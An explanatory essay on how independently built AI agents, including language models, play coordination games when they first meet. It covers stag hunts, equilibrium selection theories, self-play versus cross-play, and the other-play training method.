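# How AI systems play a coordination game when they first meet, and how far their play can be predicted

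## The problem of a first meeting

A coordination game has more than one equilibrium, and the players do badly if they aim at different ones. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In many such situations, people coordinate with strangers without speaking, because they share habits and a culture. AI systems now face these situations too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars built separately by Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which must get past one another in traffic. It also describes the coding tool Cursor, where agents built on language models from different providers work on the same program. How such systems will play when they first meet is partly an engineering problem and partly a forecasting problem,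 and game theory supplies the vocabulary for both.

### Three coordination games

A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a small table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, who want to dine together and must each pick one of two restaurants. Neither cares which one they dine at. A picks the row, B picks the column, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

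| Pure matching | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, which may be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium (from here on, an equilibrium) if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both players going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to Fabio's would eat alone. Both going to Fabio's is another, for the same reason. In a third, worse equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin to choose. Each then has an even chance of company at either restaurant, so neither gains by changing.

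In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| Stag hunt | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare, and both players prefer the first. But a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hare yields 1 whatever the other player does. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above one half. Game theorists use risk dominance to measure the appeal of the safer equilibrium.

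The third game, the battle of the sexes, brings back the restaurants but gives A and B different tastes.

| Battle of the sexes | B: Luigi's | B: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A and B would each rather eat together than apart, so the two meetings remain equilibria. But A now prefers one and B prefers the other.

Coordination sometimes requires players to do different things. When a phone call drops, one person should call back and the other should wait, because if both call, both get a busy signal. In all these games, a player who knows every equilibrium may still not know what to do. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium, if any, will come about. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), purely rational solution concepts such as the Nash equilibrium "provide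 no guidance for which equilibrium to choose" in such games.

Suppose two players have no guidance and each picks at random among m equally good options. There are m ways to match, each with probability 1/m × 1/m, so the chance of matching is m × 1/m², or 1/m. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who face ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Their expected reward is 0.1. The chance of matching is a half with two restaurants and one in a hundred with a hundred possible meeting places, even though each place is a good equilibrium.

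Success at chess, go and poker is a poor guide here, partly because those games do not have this difficulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that the optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable. A developer can therefore build a champion poker player without knowing who its opponent will be. This approach does not work for choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's, because how good a choice is depends on the partner.

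### Labels, conventions and focal points

Two people walk towards each other down a narrow corridor, and each can step to their own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and otherwise they block each other. The payoffs are the same as in the first restaurant table, but the rows and columns have different labels. A label is an option's name, position or description, as distinct from its payoffs. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a walker who looked only at payoffs would have no reason to prefer either side.

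Real walkers have habits to go on as well as payoffs. If both grew up where people keep right on stairs and pavements, both will probably step right. Keeping right is a convention, a way of playing that works only because others follow it and that could have been different. In the standard analysis, published by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to, and prefers conformity as long as nearly all the rest conform, and when some other regularity would have worked as well. All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

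Critics have disputed almost every clause of this definition. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Tyler Burge, matters for machines. Burge imagines an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. He argues that its members still follow a convention, because their language is arbitrary whether or not they know it. A player can also make the opposite mistake and take a private habit for a shared convention. In a game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, one player could switch on a light to signal to the other whether an animal was a cat or a dog. No existing convention linked the light to either animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog and called this "the natural convention" in its written reasoning.

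Players who have no convention can still coordinate through a focal point, an option they choose because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to others. Suppose the two walkers come from countries with opposite habits, and a red mat lies to the right of each. Neither has ever followed a rule about mats, but both can see that the mat makes one side stand out, so stepping onto it is more likely to work than guessing. Thomas Schelling, the economist behind the idea, asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should go to find each other. As Hu and colleagues observe, focal points of this kind come from outside the abstract game, from labels that carry meaning because the players share a context. Without that context, the labels don't provide a focal point. If one manufacturer's robot stores "left" as 0 and another's stores "right" as 0, two such robots that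 meet head-on and both choose 0 will block each other.

### Training partners, repeated partners and strangers

Many AI agents learn games by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward, and the partner during training is often the agent itself. Self-play means training or testing an agent with itself or with the partners it was trained with. If self-play converges in a coordination game, it converges to an equilibrium, and *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) notes that the agents then receive that equilibrium's payoffs for as long as they keep playing with their training partners. Which equilibrium they reach can depend on chance during training. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have conventions, to coordinate past and future selves. Self-play produces something close to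 this, a convention held by a single agent.

Cross-play means testing agents with partners from separate training runs or from other developers. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must swerve to avoid colliding. Each training run settles at random on left or right. In self-play, where robots are tested with their own training partners, they always pass safely, but the same robots crash half the time when paired across runs. A perfect self-play score is therefore no evidence that an agent will coordinate with strangers.

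The distinction between self-play and cross-play needs some adjusting for language models, which can play a game from a description without being trained on it. Hayler and colleagues count two instances of the same model as self-play, because providers may optimise their models to work well with copies of themselves, and two different models as cross-play. They also have models write programs that play the game in every role. Two programs written by the same model can still fail to coordinate when they first meet, because they may follow different conventions.

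Agents that adapt over many rounds can coordinate much more easily. Treutlein and colleagues recount a scheme of Boutilier's from 1999 in which agents choose at random among the optimal actions until they happen to coordinate, then keep repeating those actions. With m options, each round succeeds with probability 1/m, so the first match takes m rounds on average, or two evenings for A and B. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents which learn to predict one another's next action, and respond as well as they can to the prediction, eventually play something very near an equilibrium of the single-round game. This result concerns late rounds, despite the "zero-shot" in the title. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) describes the risk that agents which commit to a convention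 based on private knowledge will commit to different ones and never reconsider.

At a first meeting, agents have no earlier rounds to learn from. They face the same problem in choosing an opening move whether they will meet once or many times. When independently produced agents coordinate successfully without joint training or earlier contact, researchers call it zero-shot coordination. Agents could often solve the problem by talking. If they want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that better language skills will therefore leave fewer hard cases, namely those where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources.

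### Forecasting joint play

A forecast of play gives a probability for each action of each player, and from these a probability for each joint outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives each walker in the corridor a 0.7 chance of stepping right, and the walkers choose independently. Then both step right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both step left with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they pass with probability 0.58 and block each other with probability 0.42. In general, if A steps right with probability p and B with probability q, they pass with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

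| A steps right | B steps right | They pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row can be a fully accurate forecast of what both walkers will do. In the last row, the forecaster knows exactly what each walker will do, and they still collide. Play can therefore be predictable without being coordinated, so evidence that AI systems fail to coordinate does not by itself show that their play is hard to predict.

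Players in equilibrium can also miss each other often. The battle of the sexes has an equilibrium in which A goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. They meet at Luigi's with probability 2/9 and at Fabio's with probability 2/9, and miss each other with probability 5/9. Each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than either would get from meeting at the other's preferred restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives 2/9 for all four outcomes, which adds up to only 8/9. The two missed meetings actually have probabilities 4/9 and 1/9. The error doesn't affect the expected payoff, because a missed meeting has a payoff of zero, but it would make a forecast of missed meetings wrong.

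Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the players' choices are independent given what the forecaster already knows. Suppose A and B watch the same coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. Each goes to Luigi's half the time, and they always meet. If they tossed separate coins, each would still go to Luigi's half the time, but they would meet only half the time. The forecast for each player is the same in both cases, so the two forecasts alone cannot determine how often the players meet. A forecaster cannot assume independence for two copies of a model, or for two models that learned from much the same text.

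The players can use forecasts too. Hu and colleagues note that if an agent could predict its partner accurately, coordination would reduce to picking the best response. This works when only one player does it. Suppose A leans towards Luigi's and B towards Fabio's, each with probability 0.7, and each knows the other's leaning. If both act on their forecasts, A goes to Fabio's and B goes to Luigi's, so they always miss each other.

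The claim to be tested is that such forecasts are harder to make for AI systems than for people. Some of the motivation comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who note that people reasoning independently can often find compatible ways of playing, while agents from separate self-play runs often do not. An arbitrary habit from a training run is also hard for an outsider to guess, unlike a habit shared by a whole culture. However, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives reasons to expect language models to be unusually good at converging, including similar training data and shared design features. In its experiments, language models were better than people at finding a common answer but did comparatively badly when the task rewarded giving different answers.

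People's play in a new game is also hard to predict. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that most equilibrium concepts have not been particularly successful at predicting it. But a forecaster can give a model the same opening position a hundred times, as Hayler and colleagues did, and count the answers, which is impossible with a person. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats it as an open question what is strategically distinct about AI agents and how that might sharpen predictions of equilibrium play. A fair comparison of models and people would use the same game and labels, give the forecaster equally good information about both, and score the forecaster's probabilities for the joint outcome as well as for each player alone.

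## What game theory predicts from the payoffs alone

A forecaster who knows nothing about the players can still use the payoffs, but needs a rule that gives a single prediction for any payoff table. The most ambitious attempt at such a rule is *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), a book by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Their theory is about perfectly rational players, not real ones. But if all the players know a theory that selects one equilibrium for every game, and expect each other to follow it, each can predict what the others will do and none gains by deviating.

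### One equilibrium for every game

According to van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Harsanyi and Selten wanted a solution to give each player a single strategy, with these strategies forming an equilibrium. They also wanted the method to work for any game in any setting, so it could use only the game's mathematical structure, not history, culture or the labels on the options. In the battle of the sexes, the positions of A and B are mirror images, so the method has to treat them alike. The only equilibrium that does so is the mixed one, in which they fail to coordinate five times in nine.

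For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten break the game into parts, delete inferior actions, solve what remains and combine the solutions. If several candidate equilibria are left, they compare them in pairs. Van Damme points out awkward consequences. Listing the same action twice can change the solution, for example, and in games larger than two-by-two the risk comparisons can be circular, so that one equilibrium beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

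### Stag or hare

The pairwise comparisons use two criteria, which can disagree. They disagree, for example, in a version of the stag hunt where a hare hunter does better if the other hunter chases the stag.

| Stag hunt | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Stag-stag is payoff dominant here because it gives each hunter 4, while hare-hare gives each hunter 2.

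Risk dominance depends on what a player loses by deviating alone. A hunter who leaves stag-stag gets 3 instead of 4 and so loses 1, while a hunter who leaves hare-hare gets 0 instead of 2 and so loses 2. For a two-by-two game with two equilibria like these, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag-stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare-hare, so hare-hare is risk dominant. In the previous section's stag hunt, every loss was 1, so neither equilibrium was risk dominant.

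The same losses determine how confident a hunter must be that the partner will hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p > 2/3. If the partner is equally likely to hunt either, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 2.5. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe risk dominance in roughly these terms, as the best response to a uniform belief about the partner.

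Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule of multiplying losses from a short list of axioms. The most important one requires the same answer for any two games in which players have the same best responses. Payoff dominance violates this axiom. Suppose each hunter receives a bonus of 3 whenever the other hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect their own bonus, so stag is still the better choice only when the probability that the other hunts stag is above 2/3. But hare-hare now gives each hunter 5 and stag-stag still gives each 4, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium switches from stag to hare even though the best responses are unchanged.

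When the two criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, arguing that rational players can rely on each other to aim for what is best for all of them. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe a similar argument based on Schelling's work. It holds that the hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of deriving it from each individual's reasons. They also ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will too. They suspect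 that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

Robert Aumann, another game theorist, explained why talking may not help. Whatever a hunter plans to do, he wants his partner to hunt stag. If he hunts stag himself, he then gets 4 instead of 0, and if he hunts hare, he gets 3 instead of 2. He would therefore say "let's hunt stag" in either case, so his partner learns nothing about his plan from hearing it. Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged Aumann's argument in their postscript and, as van Damme reports, admitted that their case for payoff dominance was not compelling.

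Harsanyi later dropped it. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and uses this to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium. The solution is the equilibrium with the highest probability. This looks more like a forecast than the 1988 theory, but it doesn't give the probability of a mismatch.

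The two criteria can be poor predictors even when they agree. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on a two-by-two game in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half of the subjects chose its strategy.

### Uncertainty about the payoffs

Harsanyi and Selten also described how confused players might arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose A thinks B will follow one of the two equilibria and will hunt stag with probability z. A will hunt stag only if z is above 2/3. B doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so B expects A to hunt stag with probability 1/3. B's best response is to hunt hare, and by the same reasoning A hunts hare too. This models a first meeting because it starts from what players believe before they have any evidence about each other. The result depends on the assumption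 that every z is equally likely, which van Damme and Carlsson call somewhat ad hoc.

Their own approach replaces that assumption with uncertainty about the payoffs. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, prove that as these errors shrink towards zero in two-by-two games, players will end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium if they keep discarding any strategy that is worse than another, whatever the other player does.

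In the stag hunt, for example, suppose hunting hare has a payoff of x if the other hunter also hunts hare and x + 1 if the other hunts stag, while the payoffs for stag stay the same. The table above is the case x = 2. Before the hunt, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 4, and each hunter gets a slightly inaccurate reading of it.

1. A hunter whose reading is above 3 hunts hare, because hare has the higher expected payoff whatever the partner does.
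2. A hunter with a reading just below 3 knows that the partner's reading is as likely to be higher as lower. The partner may therefore be above 3, and so hunting hare, with a probability of nearly one half. Stag then pays at most about 2 and hare pays about 3.5, so this hunter hunts hare as well.
3. The cutoff for hare has now moved below 3, and the same reasoning applies to a hunter just under the new cutoff. It continues to apply until stag and hare pay the same against a partner who is equally likely to do either. That happens when 2 = x + 1/2, or x = 1.5.
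4. Starting from the other end, a hunter with a reading below 0 always hunts stag, and the same argument extends this upwards until it also reaches 1.5.

When x = 2, both hunters therefore hunt hare, even if their readings are so accurate that both are certain that hunting stag together would give them a higher payoff. They do so because x is not common knowledge. Each hunter has to consider what the partner thinks the hunter thinks, and so on, until the chain reaches a reading at which hare is the only sensible choice.

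Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extend this logic to games with many actions. They call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever that player believes there is at least a probability p that the others will play theirs. The smallest such p is 1/3 for hare-hare and 2/3 for stag-stag. They define a number called the belief potential, which depends on the players' information, and prove that an equilibrium whose p is below this number is the only one selected.

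Unlike a theory about learning, this argument applies to a first encounter, because the hunters meet once and work everything out in advance. But they must agree on how the payoffs and errors arise, consider extreme values of x possible, and carry out a long chain of reasoning about each other. Each must also estimate the payoffs with some error of its own. The model therefore fits two cars that each estimate the width of the same gap from their own sensors better than it fits two programs that read the same exact payoff table from a file, because the programs have no errors to reason about.

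Van Damme and Carlsson show how much depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose a successful stag hunt pays 1 and a hare is normally worth 0.9 whatever the partner does, so that hare is risk dominant by a wide margin. Both hunters plan to hunt stag, but each has an independent 5% chance of finding a hare worth more than the stag and taking it instead. A hunter who hasn't found one still expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 0.95, because the two chances are independent. That probability is high enough to make stag the better choice, so hunting stag remains an equilibrium. In the global game, stag is ruled out because both hunters' readings depend on the same x.

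The theories that agreed on risk dominance for two players disagree when there are more. Suppose n hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part. The stag is worth 1 to each hunter, and a hare is worth x to anyone who hunts one. The table gives the value of x below which each theory selects stag, calculated from the formulas in the stag hunt paper.

| Theory | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
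|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral deviation stability (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Global games, shared uncertainty about x | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Resistance dominance (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The theories differ because they make different assumptions about what a hunter believes about the others. In Güth's theory, a hunter treats the others as if they all moved together, while in Güth and Kalkofen's, a hunter treats them as if each tossed a separate coin, so ten hunters almost never all turn up. If a hare is worth 0.3 to each of three hunters, the first three theories select stag and the last selects hare. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that a single outcome also survives in a broad class of games with many players and actions, where higher actions become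 more attractive to each player when others choose higher actions. But which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors, which a forecaster is unlikely to know.

The approach may still describe people fairly well. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* says that global-game selection has strong experimental support, citing Heinemann and colleagues (2009), among others.

### Rare mistakes over the long run

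Another argument for risk dominance doesn't require the players to reason elaborately. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which strategies spread when they are currently doing well, and players' strategies occasionally change at random, or mutate. These mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that last. In two-by-two games like the stag hunt, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives when mutations are very rare. Peyton Young reached a similar result in the same year.

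To see why, suppose 30 hunters each hunt once with every other hunter in each round. In the next round, they all choose the action that had the higher average payoff, except that each hunter has a 1/100 chance of choosing the other action by mistake. If everyone is hunting stag, ten simultaneous mistakes are enough to give hare the higher payoff, and the population then switches to hare. Switching back to stag takes 21 simultaneous mistakes, which is less likely than ten by a factor of more than 10²². Over a long enough period, the population will therefore spend nearly all its time hunting hare.

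But that period is extremely long. Ten or more mistakes happen at once in about one round in four trillion, so a population that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so for trillions of rounds. Over any shorter period, its starting point predicts its play much better than risk dominance does. The result also depends on how players revise their choices, and some models in which they imitate successful players favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

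None of this predicts the opening move of two players who have no history. It could matter indirectly if both players come from a population that settled on hare long ago and still play it out of habit. A forecaster would then do better to find out what the population does than to work out what it should eventually do.

### Where simple learners end up

Many AI agents are trained before they first meet a stranger, so a forecaster can ask how that training would have led them to play. For example, two identical learners might play the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Each hunts stag with probability p, and after each round of training both shift towards the action with the higher expected payoff against the other's current behaviour.

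Stag's payoff is 4p and hare's is 2 + p, so stag's advantage is 3p − 2. If p starts at 0.7, stag's payoff is 2.8 and hare's is 2.7, so both learners shift towards stag. This raises p and stag's advantage, so p keeps rising towards 1. If p starts at 0.6, stag's payoff is 2.4 and hare's is 2.6, and the same feedback takes p down to 0. At exactly 2/3, p stays constant, but the smallest disturbance sends it towards 0 or 1. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction, which is every p above 2/3 for stag and every p below 2/3 for hare.

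The payoffs set the boundary between the two basins, and the outcome depends on which side of it the learners start. Hare's basin is twice as large as stag's, so if the starting value of p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the learners end up hunting hare two times in three. They always end up hunting hare if they begin by choosing at random, with p at 1/2, but they may end up hunting stag if they begin with a strong habit of cooperating, for instance from earlier training on other tasks.

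If the learners start with different probabilities of hunting stag, their learning speeds can also affect where they end up, even when the payoffs and starting points stay the same. Suppose A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.5. A shifts towards hare because B is unreliable, while B shifts towards stag because A is reliable. Under replicator dynamics, a standard learning rule, each learner's probability of stag, p, changes at a rate equal to p(1 − p) times stag's current advantage, multiplied by a learning speed. If both learn at the same speed, B rises above 2/3 while A is still above it, and they end up hunting stag. If A learns four times as fast as B, A drops below 2/3 before B reaches it, and they end up hunting hare.

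The training objective can also reverse the outcome. Suppose a developer trains one policy to play both roles and adjusts it to raise the average payoff of the two copies. When both hunt stag with probability p, that average is

4p² + 3p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 3p² − p + 2.

This rises with p whenever p is above 1/6, so a policy that starts at 1/2 ends up hunting stag, although two separate learners starting from the same place end up hunting hare. The outcomes differ because an increase in p now changes both copies at once, so training includes the effect of each copy's choice on the other.

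A forecaster therefore needs to know the initial policy and the training process as well as the payoffs, or to observe the trained agent directly. Real reinforcement learning agents are much more complicated than these learners, and experiments are needed to show whether they follow the same pattern. Even this simple model produces mismatches when agents from different developers meet. Suppose each developer trains a pair of identical learners from a random starting point, so that one pair in three learns to hunt stag and the rest learn to hunt hare. When learners from two developers then meet, both hunt stag with probability 1/9 and both hunt hare with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, one hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

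## Coordination between players who share no labels

Two developers could avoid such mismatches by agreeing beforehand on what their agents will do, but only in situations they can foresee. Hu and colleagues therefore asked what developers should agree on when they don't know which games their agents will play. In their version of zero-shot coordination, the developers choose a learning algorithm together, each trains an agent separately, and the agents then meet once. The agents receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest.

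The developers cannot agree on names for the actions and observations, so their agents cannot use conventions such as "pick the first option on the list" or focal points that depend on an option's name. The agents have to coordinate using only the game's rules and payoffs.

### The lever game

The two strangers score a point if they pull the same one of ten levers. If a match on one of those levers is worth only 0.9 points, an agent trained in self-play will settle on one of the other nine at random. Two separately trained agents therefore match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 points on average.

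If both agents pull the 0.9 lever instead, they earn 0.9. Both can find this lever without shared labels, because no other lever has the same payoff. Hu and colleagues point out that it is also the only lever that agents trained by self-play would never choose.

The 0.9 lever's advantage is that it is unique, and it would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2. Comparing equilibria in pairs does not show this, because the 0.9 lever ranks below each of the other nine on both payoff dominance and risk dominance. But Harsanyi and Selten also required a solution to treat interchangeable options alike, and players who do that cannot single out one of the nine.

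Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, apply the same reasoning to a game in which two players try to pick the same colour. Matching on red gives each player 10, and matching on any of three other colours gives 12. If both players pick at random among those three, they get 4 on average, so red is the natural choice when they have no other way to coordinate. The paper then changes the three payoffs to 11.9, 12 and 12.1, so that players who are certain of the payoffs could aim for the single best colour. But it cites van Damme's 1997 argument that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red.

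### Symmetries and other-play

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's actions, observations or states that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right changes nothing if the commands "left" and "right" also swap. In the lever game, each of the 9! = 362,880 ways to order the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, and all of them leave the lever that pays 0.9 where it is.

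Other-play is a training method that rewards strategies which still work when a random symmetry shuffles the partner's labels. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' strategies and J(π₁, π₂) the total reward they can expect together. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with every symmetry equally likely, φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling, and E is the average over all the draws.

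In the lever game, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose both strategies are "pull lever 3", which pays 1. A random symmetry turns the partner's lever 3 into each of the nine levers equally often, so the players match with probability 1/9. The strategy's value is 0.11, although in self-play it would be 1.
2. Suppose both strategies are "pull the 0.9 lever". No symmetry moves that lever, so the players always match and the value is 0.9.
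3. Suppose both strategies pull the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pull one of the nine. The value is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is 0.25 when q is a half. It is highest when q is 1.

Other-play therefore selects the 0.9 lever. Across 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents earned 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with strangers.

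To use other-play, a developer randomly relabels the game for each agent separately at the start of every training episode, and otherwise trains as usual. An agent cannot learn to rely on an arbitrary name, because the name keeps changing. But the developer must know the game's symmetries in advance.

Hu and colleagues also argued that developers without shared labels could not do better than other-play. Their algorithms cannot favour a strategy over its relabelled versions, so each developer in effect picks one of those versions at random. Other-play finds the strategy that scores highest on average under these random picks. A developer who expects the other to use other-play therefore has no reason to use anything else, which makes other-play an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms.

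### When other-play has more than one answer

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument. To examine it, they defined the label-free coordination game, a game between the developers that formalizes the idea of having no labels.

1. Each developer receives a copy of the same cooperative game, with the labels reshuffled at random.
2. Each runs a learning algorithm on that copy and trains a strategy for every role.
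3. The strategies are translated back into the original labels, and each developer keeps only the strategy for one role.
4. The resulting agents play together, and every developer receives the agents' total reward.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that earns the most on average if every developer uses it. Other-play solves this problem for the lever game, where it has a single best answer, but not for every game.

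In the two-stage lever game, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 in a round if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. They can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time. If they don't match, they have to guess again. If they do, they can match again either by both repeating their first choice or by both switching.

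Repeating and switching are equally good under other-play. The first round is worth 0 on average. The second is worth 1 after a match and 0 after a mismatch, so the average total is 0.5. But if the agents match in the first round and then one repeats while the other switches, they always mismatch in the second.

| Expected reward | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
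| **Agent switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This is another pure matching game, but the players must match whole strategies instead of restaurants. Other-play doesn't remove the problem because a symmetry swaps the names of the levers in both rounds at once. The swap doesn't change whether an agent repeats its first choice or switches. Shuffling labels in training therefore never pairs an agent that repeats with one that switches, so neither is prepared to play with the other.

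Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents with other-play on this game. Of these, 163 learned one of the two strategies and 157 learned the other. Agents from separate runs earned −0.03 on average, although 0.5 was possible.

Whether the problem arises can depend on the number of levers. The table shows the best second-round play under other-play for different versions of the game. The rows for two and ten levers come from Treutlein and colleagues, and the row for three comes from *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025). The row for four follows from the same reasoning.

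| Levers | After a match | After a mismatch | Single answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repeat, or switch | Guess | No |
| 3 | Repeat | Pull the lever nobody pulled | Yes |
| 4 | Repeat | Guess between the two levers already pulled, or between the other two | No |
| 10 | Repeat | Guess between the two levers already pulled | Yes |

### Breaking ties

One remedy is to add a rule for choosing among the best strategies. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a tie-breaking rule is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem, and that it is an equilibrium for all developers to use it. With the rule, agents from separate runs earn as much as the best other-play strategy earns in training, which is 0.5 in the two-stage game.

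The rule has to work without labels, so it cannot be "prefer lever 1". In this version, each developer trains several pairs of agents and keeps the pair with the highest score. A neural network with random weights, the same one for every developer, computes the score from a record of play. Before scoring, the method rewrites the record so that the first lever an agent pulls is 0, whatever its name, and the next new lever is 1. Repeating a lever is then always recorded as 0, 0 and switching as 0, 1, so the same strategy gets the higher score for every developer.

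The method fails if a developer trains no pair of the favoured kind. Assuming that each run is equally likely to learn either strategy, the chance of this is 1/4 with two pairs and 1/256 with eight. The expected rewards below follow from these probabilities.

| Pairs trained by each developer | Expected reward | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
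| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The measurements come from only ten groups of trained agents, which may explain the difference in the third row.

Treutlein and colleagues do not regard this as a success. The researchers who set up the problem wanted agents that coordinate without arbitrary agreements, and a shared random network is one. Treutlein and colleagues also think that repeating is the sensible strategy, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried favoured it. They conclude that the label-free problem does not capture what zero-shot coordination was meant to achieve.

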